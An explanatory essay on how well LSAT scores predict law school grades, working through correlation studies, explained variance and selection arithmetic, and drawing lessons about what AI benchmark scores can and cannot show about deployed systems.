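# How well LSAT scores predict law school performance, and what that suggests about AI benchmarks and deployment

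## The test, the correlation and the question about AI

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) is a standardised exam for law school applicants, mainly in the United States and Canada. Law schools use the scores to judge which applicants will do well in their courses, and researchers have compared the scores with students' later grades since the late 1940s. Within a typical school, LSAT scores account for about 14 percent of the variance in first-year grades. Developers, buyers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) use the results of tests called benchmarks to judge how a system will perform. If a respected admission test accounts for about 14 percent of the variance in the grades it was designed to predict, how much should anyone infer from an AI benchmark score?

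The 14 percent is the share of the variation in law school grades that LSAT scores explain, not the share of students whose performance the test predicts correctly. It therefore doesn't show that the LSAT is close to worthless, or that a benchmark on which a model scores 90 percent is a far better test.

### The exam and how schools use it

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), a not-for-profit organisation, develops and runs the LSAT. The exam has two scored sections of logical reasoning, in which candidates analyse short arguments, and one of reading comprehension. LSAC uses another, unscored section to try out new questions. Candidates also write an unscored essay, which goes to the schools. Scores run from 120 to 180, and the median is about 150. According to LSAC's *About the LSAT*, the exam measures reasoning, reading and writing skills that students need in law school and in the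 profession.

More than 80,000 people applied to law school in the admission cycle that ended in the summer of 2026, according to LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026). Many took the LSAT more than once. The monthly figures in LSAC's *Test Registrants and Test Takers* add up to about 170,000 attempts over the seven sittings from August 2025 to April 2026, and first-time test takers made fewer than half of them. Schools therefore often have several scores for one applicant and must choose between the average and the highest. The choice slightly changes how well the scores predict grades.

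Accreditation rules have long pushed law schools to use an admissions test. Standard 503 of the American Bar Association (ABA), whose legal education council accredits law schools, requires one, such as the LSAT or the Graduate Record Exam, a general test for postgraduate study. TaxProf Blog's *Test-Optional Admissions* (2026) reports that schools can apply for an exemption to admit all of their students without a test score, up from an earlier limit of 10 percent, and that in August 2026 the council gave them three more years to apply. The council wants data from more schools before it decides whether to reconsider the requirement.

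Schools that use the score usually combine it with the applicant's undergraduate GPA, often in a formula that LSAC calculates to each school's specification. LSAC's *Cautionary Guidance Concerning LSAT Scores and Related Services* advises schools to treat the score as one criterion among several and to check how well it predicts their own students' grades. It strongly discourages minimum scores unless a school has evidence that students who score below the minimum struggle with the coursework. LSAC also asks employers not to seek LSAT scores when hiring, because nobody has validated the test for any purpose other than admission.

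### A class of five students

Researchers summarise the link between LSAT scores and law school grades with a correlation, written *r*, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two follow a straight line. A correlation of 1 means that every student falls exactly on a rising line, while 0 means that a straight line doesn't help predict grades from scores.

| Student | LSAT score | First-year average | Average predicted from score | Actual minus predicted |
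|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 152 | 2.7 | 2.76 | −0.06 |
| Omar | 154 | 2.5 | 2.88 | −0.38 |
| Lena | 156 | 3.8 | 3.00 | +0.80 |
| Paul | 158 | 2.9 | 3.12 | −0.22 |
| Ines | 160 | 3.1 | 3.24 | −0.14 |

The mean of the five first-year averages is 3.0. Someone who didn't know the students' scores could do no better than guess 3.0 for each student. Those guesses would miss by 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Statisticians square the misses, so that errors above and below don't cancel and large errors weigh more, and then add them up, which gives 1.00 here. Dividing this total by the number of students would give the variance, the usual measure of spread, but doing so wouldn't affect the comparison that follows.

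Suppose the guesser can now see the LSAT scores and draws the straight line that makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. For this class, the line passes through 3.0 at a score of 156 and rises by 0.06 of a grade point for each LSAT point, which gives the predictions in the fourth column. The squared misses now add up to 0.856. Knowing the scores has removed 0.144 of the original 1.00, and this share, 14.4 percent, is called the explained variance.

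The correlation comes from the same figures. For each student, multiply the distance from the mean score by the distance from the mean grade. Ruth is 4 points below the mean score and 0.3 below the mean grade, which gives 1.2. Omar adds 1.0, Lena nothing, Paul −0.2 and Ines 0.4, for a total of 2.4. Then divide by the square root of the two spreads multiplied together (the squared distances add up to 40 for the scores and 1.00 for the grades):

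*r* = 2.4 / √(40 × 1.00) ≈ 0.38

and 0.38 × 0.38 ≈ 0.144. With one predictor and a straight line, squaring the correlation always gives the explained variance, which is why people also call it *r* squared. "Explained" is a technical word here. It does not imply that a high score causes a high grade, only that the two go together to that extent.

The explained variance is 14.4 percent however we define a correct prediction, because the calculation doesn't involve counting correct predictions. The share of predictions that are correct does depend on the definition. The line predicts the grades of two of the five students, Ruth and Ines, to within 0.2 of a grade point, and four of the five to within 0.4. If a school only wants to know which of two students will do better, the student with the higher LSAT score also has the higher grade in seven of the ten possible pairs. That is a little better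 than the test would do in a large class with the same correlation and bell-shaped distributions of scores and grades, where the figure would be about 62 pairs in 100.

The correlation also doesn't measure how well the class is doing. If every student's average fell by half a point, the correlation would still be 0.38, because the differences between students would not change. A school where everyone passes could therefore report the same correlation as one where a third of the class fails.

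### Where the 14 percent comes from

Lani Guinier, a law professor at Harvard, gave the figure in an interview for Frontline's *Secrets of the SAT*, a public-television documentary on admission tests. With Jane Balin and Michelle Fine, Guinier had compared the LSAT scores and grades of 981 students at the University of Pennsylvania Law School. The scores accounted for 14 percent of the variance in first-year grades and 15 percent in the second year, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.37 and 0.39. LSAC's national studies land in the same region. LSAC's *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results* (2026) gives a mean correlation for the 2025 study of 0.38 with each student's highest score and 0.42 with the average score, or roughly 14 and 18 percent of the variance. (Both describe students who enrolled; LSAC's estimates for whole applicant pools, where scores are more spread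 out, are higher.)

Guinier called the relationship "very modest" and pointed out that height predicts weight better than a test score predicts first-year grades, which is a fair way to convey the size of the correlation. In the interview, Guinier also recalled an LSAC employee saying that nationwide the test was "nine percent better than random". The nine percent was probably the share of variance in grades that scores explain, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.30. This description is less helpful because "better than random" suggests that the test produces nine percent more right guesses than chance would, which explained variance doesn't measure.

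### What the score is supposed to predict

Psychometricians, who study tests and measurement, call the later outcome that a test is meant to predict the criterion. For the LSAT it has nearly always been a student's average grade in the first year of law school. Frank Bowles, the director of admissions at Columbia University, proposed the exam in a letter of May 1945 and put "high predictive value as a measure of success in law school" at the top of a list of requirements. LSAC's *LSAT Validity and ABA Standard 503* describes the first check of whether the exam predicted grades. In the autumn of 1947, first-year students at nine law schools took a three-hour trial version, and at the end of the academic year researchers compared their results with their grades.

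Grades were a convenient measure because every school already recorded them, but schools also cared about other things. In its *Excerpt from Memo to Law Schools Announcing Permanent Validity Study Service* (1969), LSAC, the test's sponsor, described checking scores against "a criterion of later success, usually grades", and granted that predicting grades might not be the most important function of admissions. Guinier went much further, arguing that law schools exist to produce lawyers who can solve problems and that no one had shown that an admission test could identify them. A reader can accept the 0.38 correlation and still think that predicting grades is a narrow measure of the test's value.

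In LSAC's *Measuring the LSAT's Predictive Validity* (2025), Anna Topczewski defines predictive validity as how well a test correlates with the outcome it is supposed to predict. In practice, a claim of predictive validity also needs to specify the population and how the score will be used, because a correlation among students at one school may not hold at another, and evidence that supports an admission decision does not automatically support a hiring decision.

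Predictive validity is separate from score consistency, which is how far a test gives the same result when repeated. The LSAT is very consistent, with LSAC reporting a coefficient above 0.90 out of a possible 1.0. A bathroom scale that shows the same weight every morning is also consistent, but it would be a poor way to predict who will finish a marathon. LSAC, like most psychometricians, calls consistency "reliability". Engineers use that word for how dependably a system in use does its task correctly across different cases and repeated tries, which is the meaning that matters for AI.

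Evidence of predictive validity also arrives late, because LSAC has to wait for people to take the test, apply, enrol and finish a year of courses before schools can send in the grades. In August 2024 it replaced the exam's analytical reasoning section, known as logic games, with a second section of logical reasoning. The first students to apply with scores from the new format started law school in the autumn of 2025, so the results that LSAC published in February 2026 do not cover them. Topczewski expects predictive validity to stay the same, arguing that both versions measure the same skills. That is a reasonable forecast, but LSAC needs the students' grades to test it.

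### Benchmarks and the decisions that rest on them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A programming benchmark might consist of 500 bugs from real software projects. Each model tries to fix every bug, and its score is the share of fixes that pass tests it has not seen. Deployment means that an organisation puts a system to work. Customers type vague requests, some documents are incomplete, the system may have access to email or a payment account, and mistakes have consequences for someone.

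Several kinds of decision rely on inferring how an AI model will behave elsewhere from how it behaves on a test. A hospital or law firm may use published scores to shortlist AI products to buy. A developer compares a new model with the previous one before release, and may also test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A low score on the cyberattack test is reassuring, and the developer may release the model with fewer safeguards because of it. The European Union's AI Act also lists benchmarks and evaluations of capability among the criteria regulators use to decide whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

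The inference assumes that a system will tend to do in use (its propensity) what it can do when asked (its capability). Suppose a law firm gives an AI assistant fifty case citations and asks which are real. The assistant looks them up and gets forty-nine right, so it has the capability. The following week, a lawyer in a hurry asks it to draft a motion by five o'clock and does not mention checking citations. The test result does not show whether the assistant will look them up this time, because that depends on its propensity. A firm that bought the product because of the test could still file a motion that cites a nonexistent case.

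Law students also differ in how consistently they work. Nearly everyone tries hard on the LSAT, but over a year of law school only some keep up with the reading. The first-year average reflects those habits as well as ability, because schools grade the work students actually did. Differences in habits probably explain some of the variance in first-year averages that the LSAT does not.

### What a fair comparison would need

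A benchmark score of 90 percent should not be compared with an explained variance of 14 percent, because they measure different things. The 90 percent is the share of benchmark questions answered correctly, which corresponds to the number of questions a candidate gets right on the LSAT. The AI equivalent of the 14 percent would be the share of the variation between AI systems, in some outcome after deployment, that their benchmark scores explain.

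Measuring how well a test score predicts a later outcome requires a group of people for whom both are known. LSAC has this data for law students. The score is on file before the student enrols, the school supplies the first-year average, and a researcher can match the two for hundreds of people who took similar courses under similar grading. Applicants who didn't enrol at a school have no grades there, so the data is incomplete, but there is still enough to study.

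Suppose a bank deploys a customer-service assistant that scored 92 percent on a benchmark, and over six months it settles 80 percent of customers' requests correctly. That result may be all the bank needs to know about the assistant, but it doesn't show whether benchmark scores predict performance, because a correlation can't be calculated from one system. To find one, someone would have to give perhaps thirty assistants with a range of scores the same work, with similar customers, and judge the results by the same standard. Even a high correlation would only help the bank choose between assistants. It wouldn't show whether the best one was good enough to trust with customers' money, just as the LSAT's correlation of 0.38 doesn't show how many law students will pass.

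The LSAT's 14 percent cannot substitute for the missing AI figure either. Researchers calculated it for one exam and one outcome, using students for whom they had observed both. An AI benchmark could predict its own outcome much better or much worse.

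## Correlation studies of LSAT scores and first-year grades

Most of the evidence that LSAT scores predict grades comes from LSAC's correlation studies. LSAC calculates a separate correlation for each participating law school, roughly 150 in all, and averages them to get the national figure of about 0.4.

### Why each school has its own correlation

A law school grade mostly shows how a student did compared with classmates, because many schools grade on a curve, requiring teachers to award grades in fixed proportions. *Becoming Gentlemen* (Guinier, Fine and colleagues, 1994) describes the curve at the University of Pennsylvania. In each first-year course, about 20 percent of students received the grade Excellent, 40 percent Good and 40 percent Qualified, the lowest ordinary pass. A student in the bottom group got a Qualified even if the same exam would have earned a top grade at a school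 with weaker students.

Suppose two schools of equal size grade on the same curve. The mean LSAT score is 150 at one and 165 at the other. Within each school, the scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the correlation between scores and grades is 0.40. If the students from both schools were pooled, the correlation would be much lower.

The correlation is again the average product of the distances from the two means (the covariance) divided by the two standard deviations. If we measure grades in units of their own standard deviation, the covariance within each school is 0.40 × 4 × 1 = 1.6. Pooling the students leaves it at 1.6, because both schools have the same mean grade. But the scores are now spread around a common mean of 157.5, which is 7.5 points from either school's own mean. Their variance rises from 16 to 16 + 7.5² = 72.25, and their standard deviation from 4 to 8.5:

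*r* = 1.6 / (8.5 × 1) ≈ 0.19

The explained variance falls from 16 percent to less than 4 percent, even though the scores rank the students within each school as well as before. Pooling can also inflate the correlation. If the school with the higher scores gave everyone higher grades, part of the pooled correlation would come from the schools' grading policies. In LSAC's 2025 study, schools' mean scores ranged from about 145 to about 170, a wider gap than in the example.

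Schools also use different grading scales. At Pennsylvania, the mean first-year average was 0.93 for men and 0.77 for women, which would be very low at a school that grades out of 4. In the LSAC report *Predictive Validity of the LSAT*, Anthony, Dalessandro and Trierweiler (2016) therefore converted first-year averages to a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The conversion doesn't affect the correlation within a class, because every student keeps the same relative position. But a 50 at one school still may not represent the same performance as a 50 at another.

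For most schools, LSAC combines the three most recent entering classes, because results from a single class are unstable. In a class of about 150 students, with a true correlation of 0.42, chance would typically move the observed correlation by about 0.07 in either direction. With 450 students, this falls to about 0.04. The studies cover only full-time students, and the national summaries leave out Canadian schools and schools without American Bar Association accreditation.

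### From nine schools to an annual study

In a 1945 letter, Frank Bowles asked for a test that offered more than predictive value. LSAC lists seven requirements from the letter, including low cost, easily interpreted results and a length of no more than an hour and a half. Henry Chauncey, who directed the College Entrance Examination Board, replied five days later that some of these might have to give way to others. The 1947 trial version lasted three hours, twice the limit Bowles had requested.

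The first official LSAT took place on 28 February 1948, before the students who had taken the trial version finished their first year. Their grades came too late to influence that exam, but the test's developers used the results when they prepared the second version, for February 1949. In 1950, W. B. Schrader and M. Olsen reported on a series of studies begun the year before. They found a correlation of 0.44 between LSAT scores and first-year grades, and of 0.52 when they combined the scores with a measure of earlier academic success. Squaring these correlations shows that LSAT scores alone accounted for about 19 percent of the variance in first-year grades, and the combination for about 27 percent.

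In 1965 the Law School Admission Test Council, as LSAC was then called, began offering every member school a free study of its own students. By June 1968 it had completed 128 studies for 97 schools, and it voted to make the service permanent. The national summaries are largely a by-product of this service. Schools take part to learn how well LSAT scores and college grades predict their own students' performance, and how much weight to give each in their admission formulas.

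Wightman (1993), in *Predictive Validity of the LSAT*, summarised the results for 167 schools that took part every year from 1990 to 1992. The median correlation with first-year averages was 0.41 for the LSAT and 0.26 for undergraduate GPA, so they explained about 17 and 7 percent of the variance in those averages. Wightman also tested schools' formulas for predicting grades on later classes, and the results supported their use. Testing on later classes is necessary because a formula fits the students used to calculate it a little better than it fits anyone else, and admissions offices need predictions for future students. Anthony and colleagues ran a similar check two decades later, using each school's 2013 formula to predict the grades of the next class.

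The correlations in that later report were a little lower. Across 151 schools, the mean correlation for the LSAT alone was 0.37 in the 2013 study and 0.39 in the 2014 study, which means that scores explained about 14 and 15 percent of the variance in first-year grades. The correlations have since recovered, and LSAC's yearly mean correlations for students' average LSAT scores stayed between 0.38 and 0.42 from 2016 to 2025.

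Each study shares two of its three entering classes with the one before, so the ten similar figures are weaker evidence of stability than ten independent results would be. Only studies at least three years apart have no classes in common. The figures for 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2025 are 0.41, 0.40, 0.39 and 0.42, which is still a narrow range.

LSAC describes the results from 1950 as "remarkably consistent" with current ones. The correlation among enrolled students has stayed near 0.4, but the exam and the competition for places have both changed a good deal. The correlation at a school depends partly on how selective the school is, so a better test could have raised the figure while a narrower range of students lowered it. We therefore can't tell from the stable correlation whether the test itself has been equally good throughout.

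### The 2025 results

The latest study covers 154 schools with an average of 457 students each, or about 70,000 students in total. At most schools, these students entered in the autumns of 2022, 2023 and 2024. The table gives LSAC's uncorrected correlations with first-year averages and the squares of those correlations, which are the proportion of variance explained. The correlations describe enrolled students only.

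| Predictor | Mean correlation | Mean squared | Lowest school | Highest school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average LSAT score | 0.42 | 17.6% | 0.15 (2%) | 0.61 (37%) |
| Highest LSAT score | 0.38 | 14.4% | 0.10 (1%) | 0.58 (34%) |
| Undergraduate GPA | 0.24 | 5.8% | 0.00 (0%) | 0.48 (23%) |
| Average LSAT score and GPA | 0.50 | 25.0% | 0.23 (5%) | 0.71 (50%) |
| Highest LSAT score and GPA | 0.47 | 22.1% | 0.21 (4%) | 0.71 (50%) |

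Every school counts equally in these means, whether it contributed 68 students or 1,555. Squaring a mean correlation also slightly understates the mean of the squares, because it leaves out the variance between schools. With that variance added back, the LSAT explains about 18.3 percent of the variance in first-year grades at the average school with average scores, and 15.3 percent with highest scores. The correction is small, but it shows that the decimal places in these estimates mean little.

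College grades add a good deal to the prediction despite their low correlation of 0.24. Within a typical school, LSAT scores and undergraduate GPA are almost unrelated, with a mean correlation of −0.05, so each carries information that the other lacks. The standard formula for two predictors shows how they combine. If *a* and *b* are their correlations with the outcome and *c* is their correlation with each other, the variance they explain together is:

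*R*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2*abc*) / (1 − *c*²)

With 0.42, 0.24 and −0.05, this comes to about 0.245, close to the 25 percent in the table. If LSAT scores and college grades had a strong positive correlation, the second predictor would have given the school much of the same information as the first.

The LSAT contributes more than GPA to the combined prediction. In the 2014 study, Anthony and colleagues found that the two predictors together explained about 23 percent of the variance in grades. LSAT scores accounted for about 59 percent of that explained variance and GPA for 41 percent. The 59 percent is easy to misread as a share of all the variance in grades, which would make the LSAT look about four times as informative as it was.

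The correlation between undergraduate GPA and first-year law school grades has fallen from 0.27 to 0.24 since 2016. LSAC argues that college grades have risen so far that they no longer separate the strongest students, and reports that the mean GPA rose from 3.34 to 3.56 while the standard deviation fell from 0.20 to 0.16. This explanation is plausible, but those standard deviations match the ones in LSAC's tables for how much average GPA varies between schools, so they don't directly show that students within a school have become harder to tell apart.

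The correlations in the table vary across schools, which a single national figure would not show. Average LSAT scores explained about 2 percent of the variance in grades at one school and 37 percent at another. But just over half of schools had correlations in the 0.40s, and the middle half ranged from 0.38 to 0.47, which means LSAT scores explained 14 to 22 percent of the variance.

Chance accounts for some of this spread. If every school had the same true correlation, the observed correlations would still have a standard deviation of about 0.04 or 0.05. The actual standard deviation was 0.08, so the true correlations differ too. Schools differ in how wide a range of scores they admit, and probably also in how they teach and examine. A dean who wants to know how well the LSAT predicts grades at their own school should therefore look at the school's own report before the national mean.

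### Checks by researchers outside LSAC

LSAC owns the test it evaluates, chooses the method and publishes the summaries. It says the results "document and support the strong predictive validity of LSAT scores", but the mean correlation is 0.42, which is weaker than "strong" suggests.

Schools supply the grades and receive their own results, and LSAC publishes the lowest correlations along with the rest, which makes it harder to overstate how well the LSAT predicts grades. But schools choose whether to take part, and outsiders can't recalculate the means because the summaries contain no student records. Results from researchers with their own data are therefore useful, even when they cover only one or two schools.

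The Pennsylvania study is especially useful because Guinier was a critic of admission tests. The law school gave Guinier and colleagues an anonymous list of students with their LSAT scores, college grades, gender and law school averages. From 901 first-year students, they calculated a regression, which is a straight-line prediction from several predictors at once:

first-year average = −2.654 + 0.048 × LSAT score + 0.410 × undergraduate GPA (+ 0.161 for men)

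The LSAT then had a top score of 48, and the students' mean was about 41. With a score of 41 and an undergraduate GPA of 3.5, the formula predicts a first-year average of 0.75 for a woman and 0.91 for a man.

Together, the three predictors explained 23 percent of the variance in first-year averages. We can estimate each predictor's share by multiplying its coefficient by its standard deviation, dividing by the standard deviation of the first-year averages (about 0.51) and squaring the result. This gives (0.048 × 4.13 / 0.51)², or about 15 percent, for the LSAT, about 6 percent for undergraduate GPA and about 2 percent for gender. The method assumes the predictors are uncorrelated, which is only roughly true, but the three shares do add up to 23 percent.

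These figures are very close to LSAC's, although they come from one selective school, an older version of the test and researchers with no stake in defending it. Guinier and LSAC have little reason to disagree about the size of the correlation, even though they disagree about whether law schools should rely on the LSAT.

The regression also showed a gap between men and women that a correlation between scores and grades can't show. Men's first-year averages at Pennsylvania were about a third of a standard deviation higher than women's. Neither LSAT scores nor college grades would have predicted this gap, because men and women entered with nearly identical scores and grades. Guinier and colleagues argued from surveys and interviews that the school's teaching methods, particularly questioning students in front of large classes, alienated many women.

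Alexia Brunet Marks and Scott Moss followed about 1,400 students at two law schools in *What Predicts Law Student Success?* (2016). Unlike LSAC's studies, their regression included other details from the application files, such as the applicant's college, major and work experience. With these held constant, LSAT scores predicted law school grades less well, and undergraduate grades better, than people commonly assume. This is compatible with a correlation of about 0.4, which measures how well the LSAT score predicts grades by itself. Marks and Moss measured how much the score adds for a school that has already read the rest of the file.

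### Which calculations give 14 percent

Squaring any correlation from about 0.37 to 0.38 gives 14 percent. LSAC's yearly mean correlations fall in this range several times, depending on whether the researcher uses a student's average or highest score. The next table shows the squares of the yearly means that LSAC reports.

| Study year | Average score: *r* | Explained variance | Highest score: *r* | Explained variance |
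|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.41 | 17% | 0.38 | 14% |
| 2017 | 0.41 | 17% | 0.38 | 14% |
| 2018 | 0.41 | 17% | 0.38 | 14% |
| 2019 | 0.40 | 16% | 0.37 | 14% |
| 2020 | 0.40 | 16% | 0.36 | 13% |
| 2021 | 0.38 | 14% | 0.35 | 12% |
| 2022 | 0.39 | 15% | 0.35 | 12% |
| 2023 | 0.40 | 16% | 0.36 | 13% |
| 2024 | 0.42 | 18% | 0.37 | 14% |
| 2025 | 0.42 | 18% | 0.38 | 14% |

The latest study gives 14 percent only when highest LSAT scores are used. With average scores, 14 percent was the right figure in 2021 and in the 2013 study by Anthony and colleagues.

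Students' average LSAT scores predict their grades slightly better than their highest scores do. In 2025, when LSAC combined each kind of score with undergraduate GPA, the average was the better predictor at 138 of the 154 schools. This is probably because, for students who took the test more than once, the highest score is more likely to come from a lucky day, while an average evens out some of the luck.

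The 14 percent that Guinier quoted to Frontline came from Pennsylvania alone. It agrees with LSAC's later figures because the correlation at Pennsylvania happened to be near the national mean.

The law professor Richard Sander argued that admission preferences harm black law students by placing them at schools where they get low grades. Lempert, Kidder and colleagues (2006) replied in *Affirmative Action in American Law Schools* that in Sander's own data from twenty law schools, LSAT scores and college grades together explained only 14 percent of the differences in law school grades. Race and gender explained another 6 percent, and the remaining 80 percent came from causes that nobody had identified or measured.

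The 14 percent from Lempert and colleagues is for the LSAT and college grades together, so the comparable figure from LSAC's 2025 study is 22 or 25 percent. The sample of schools, or the way Sander combined their students, may account for the difference. Using the 14 percent as the figure for the LSAT alone attributes to the test what both predictors explained together.

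## What 14 percent explained variance means for a decision

How much an LSAT score helps an admissions office depends on the decision. The score has a correlation of 0.38 with law school grades, so it explains 14 percent of their variance. This barely improves a forecast of one student's grades, but a school that picks the highest scorers from a large group can expect their grades to average well above those of the whole group.

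### Four calculations from one correlation

Suppose that LSAT scores and first-year averages are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.38. If we measure each in standard deviations from its mean, the best prediction of a student's first-year average is 0.38 times their LSAT score. A student who scores 1 standard deviation above the mean on the LSAT therefore has a predicted first-year average 0.38 standard deviations above the mean.

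Actual grades scatter around the predictions. As a share of the standard deviation of all grades, the standard deviation of this scatter is:

√(1 − *r*²) = √(1 − 0.144) ≈ 0.925

The typical error is therefore only 7.5 percent smaller than if the school ignored the scores and predicted the average grade for everyone. Suppose first-year grade averages have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Without a score, the school can be 95 percent confident that a student's average will fall between 2.22 and 3.78. For a student who scored 1 standard deviation above the mean, the range is 2.43 to 3.88, which is higher but almost as wide.

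*On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction* (Piaget-Rossel and Rousson, 2024) recommends reporting this narrowing alongside explained variance, to remind readers how hard it is to make accurate predictions about individuals. Its example is the heights of 1,078 English fathers and their sons, which have a correlation of 0.50. The 95 percent range for the son of a man 160 cm tall runs from 156.2 to 180.5 cm. For the son of a man 180 cm tall, it runs from 166.5 to 190.7 cm, so the two ranges overlap by 14 cm. The correlation would have to reach 0.87 for knowing the father's height to halve the width of the range.

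A school may only want to know which of two students will do better. If it picks two at random, the chance that the one with the higher score also gets the higher grade is:

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π = 0.5 + 0.390/3.142 ≈ 0.624

The arcsine is in radians. Ranking students by score puts about 62 of every 100 pairs in the right order, compared with 50 for a coin toss. By the same formula, a student in the top half for scores has about a 62 percent chance of finishing in the top half for grades.

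The last calculation concerns a group. In a normal distribution, the mean of the top tenth is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the proportion selected, or 0.1755/0.10 = 1.755 standard deviations above the overall mean. Multiplying by the correlation gives the group's average grade:

0.38 × 1.755 ≈ 0.67 standard deviations above the mean

On the grading scale above, the top tenth of scorers would average about 3.27. A student with that average would rank above roughly three-quarters of the class.

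### Sturm and Guinier's objection

Sturm and Guinier (1996) argued in *The Future of Affirmative Action* that selecting people by test score is unfair and does a poor job of finding those who will perform well. They put the correlation between the best employment tests and job performance at about 0.3, and squared it to conclude that the tests explain 9 percent of the variation in performance.

They also called LSAT scores "weak predictors of performance in law school". At Pennsylvania, the explained variance was 14 percent in the first year, 15 percent in the second and 21 percent in the third. For the University of Texas, they cited an expert's declaration in *Hopwood v. Texas*, a lawsuit over the law school's use of race in admissions. Among white students there, the correlation between LSAT scores and first-year grades was 0.24, or about 6 percent of the variance. Among black students,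 LSAT scores and college grades together explained 8 percent, but only with a formula that no school could sensibly use for admissions, because it predicted better law school grades for students with worse college grades.

Besides squared correlations, the argument draws on what happened after a scoring error on the 1976 version of the US military's entrance test let in more than 300,000 recruits who had actually failed. According to research that Sturm and Guinier cite, these recruits completed their training, did not leave at unusually high rates and were promoted only slightly less often than recruits with higher scores. This is good evidence that a cut-off can exclude many people who would have done the job adequately. It doesn't show that the scores were uninformative, since the higher scorers still did a little better.

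Sturm and Guinier also objected to ranking people whose scores are close together, and the arithmetic supports their objection. At a school where LSAT scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, a student who scored one point higher than another has about a 53 percent chance of getting the higher grade. With a ten-point gap, the chance is about 77 percent.

Another of their arguments applies less well to the LSAT. They cited research finding that adding SAT scores to applicants' high school rank gave colleges only one or two more correct forecasts of graduation per thousand. LSAT scores add much more to undergraduate GPA. In LSAC's 2025 study, GPA alone explained about 6 percent of the variance in first-year law school grades, and adding LSAT scores raised this to between 22 and 25 percent.

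### Why the gain from selection depends on r

Hubert Brogden, who worked on personnel selection for the US Army, objected to judging tests by how much they reduce prediction errors. An employer choosing among applicants mainly wants the people it hires to perform better on average. Brogden (1949), in *A New Coefficient*, therefore compared the gain from using a test with the gain from perfect selection, in which the employer knows in advance how well every applicant would perform.

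For the top tenth of LSAT scorers, the gain in grades is 0.38 × 1.755 standard deviations. A school that could see future grades and admit the top tenth would gain 1.755. Dividing one by the other gives:

(0.38 × 1.755) / 1.755 = 0.38

The 1.755 cancels, as would the figure for any other cut-off, so the test achieves 38 percent of the possible gain, well above the 14 percent of variance it explains. This result requires that scores and grades have a straight-line relation and distributions of the same shape. If either condition fails, an employer can calculate the ratio directly from the average performance of the people selected. In Brogden's worked example, the overall mean is 4.00, the people selected by the test average 4.91, and perfect selection would give an average of 6.02, so the test achieves 45 percent of the possible gain.

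Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, also reject squaring a correlation to judge the size of an effect. They imagine a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The correlation with the total payoff is 0.447 for the nickel and 0.894 for the dime. Squaring these gives 20 and 80 percent, which makes the dime look four times as important, although it is worth only twice as much.

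They also list familiar correlations for comparison, including 0.44 between height and weight among American adults. Guinier had used height and weight as an example of a stronger relationship than the one between test scores and first-year grades. It is only slightly stronger, since LSAC's latest figures for test scores and first-year grades are 0.38 and 0.42.

But Funder and Ozer go too far in treating the squared correlation as misleading in only one direction. The 14 percent figure understates the average gain from selection, which is 38 percent of the possible gain, and overstates the improvement in an individual forecast, which is 7.5 percent. Their preferred display, a table of successes and failures, also needs care. For a correlation of 0.38, the usual formula gives 69 successes per 100 people in the higher group. When continuous measures such as scores and grades are split at the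 median, the figure is about 62. They give a correction in a footnote that brings the two figures close together.

A well-known defence of small percentages comes from baseball. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, calculated how much of the variance in a single turn at bat comes from differences in skill between major league players. Players get a hit about 27 percent of the time, and their true averages have a standard deviation of about 0.025:

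0.025² / (0.27 × 0.73) ≈ 0.003

Batting skill explains about a third of 1 percent of the variance in whether a baseball player gets a hit in a single at-bat. When Abelson asked psychologists and graduate students at Yale to estimate this figure, the median of their 61 answers was 25 percent. Skill can still matter a great deal, because luck tends to average out over a season's many at-bats. Over 550 at-bats, the same differences in skill would explain about 64 percent of the variance in players' batting averages.

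The baseball example offers limited support for using the LSAT. Abelson expected no such improvement for measures that already summarise many events, and a first-year average already summarises a year of exams. Admitting 200 students instead of one makes the average gain more predictable but doesn't make any one student's grades easier to predict.

Test developers can make a modest correlation look more impressive by comparing the top and bottom scorers. *Understanding What the Numbers Mean* (Bridgeman, Burton and Cline, 2008) did this with the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for its maker, the Educational Testing Service. Within a department, students in the top quarter for GRE scores were three to five times as likely to earn a perfect 4.0 average as those in the bottom quarter. With a correlation of 0.38, about 20 percent of students in the top quarter for scores would finish in the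 top tenth for grades, against 3 percent of those in the bottom quarter. That gap is useful to a school looking for outstanding students, but four out of five high scorers still wouldn't reach the top tenth.

Brogden's method assumes that performance comes in units with a fixed value, such as objects produced or errors made, but law school grades often don't have one. Many law schools grade on a curve, so a school that admitted only students from the top tenth would have the same average grade as before. It would need another measure, perhaps a common exam, to see whether its students had learned more.

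### How many applicants would succeed anyway

The value of a test also depends on what share of applicants is accepted and what share would succeed without selection. Industrial psychologists have long used the Taylor-Russell tables, published in 1939, to combine these two proportions with the test's correlation and predict how many of those hired will succeed. If the correlation is 0.38 and half of the applicants would succeed, choosing the top half by score raises the success rate from 50 to 62 percent, and choosing only the top tenth raises it to 76 percent.

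*Predictive validities* (Schonemann and Heene, 2009) used the same approach to criticize the GRE. In its example, 60 of every 100 applicants would graduate, the school admits 30, and the test's correlation with graduation is 0.15. The school admits 20 applicants who would graduate and 10 who wouldn't, and rejects 40 who would and 30 who wouldn't, so half of its decisions are correct. The paper compares this with a figure of 60 percent for random admission and concludes that the test makes admissions decisions worse.

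But 60 percent is the result of admitting everyone. If a school had only 30 places and filled them by lottery, it would on average make 46 correct decisions, admitting 18 applicants who would graduate and rejecting 28 who wouldn't. Using even this weak test, with its correlation of 0.38, the school would make about 56 correct decisions, and about 23 of the 30 students it admitted would graduate.

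The warning about rejecting applicants who would succeed still holds. If 95 percent of all students would pass the first year, about 85 percent of the bottom tenth of LSAT scorers would still pass. A school that rejected this group to prevent failures would turn away nearly six students who would have passed for every one who would have failed. That would be hard to justify if the school had places for them all.

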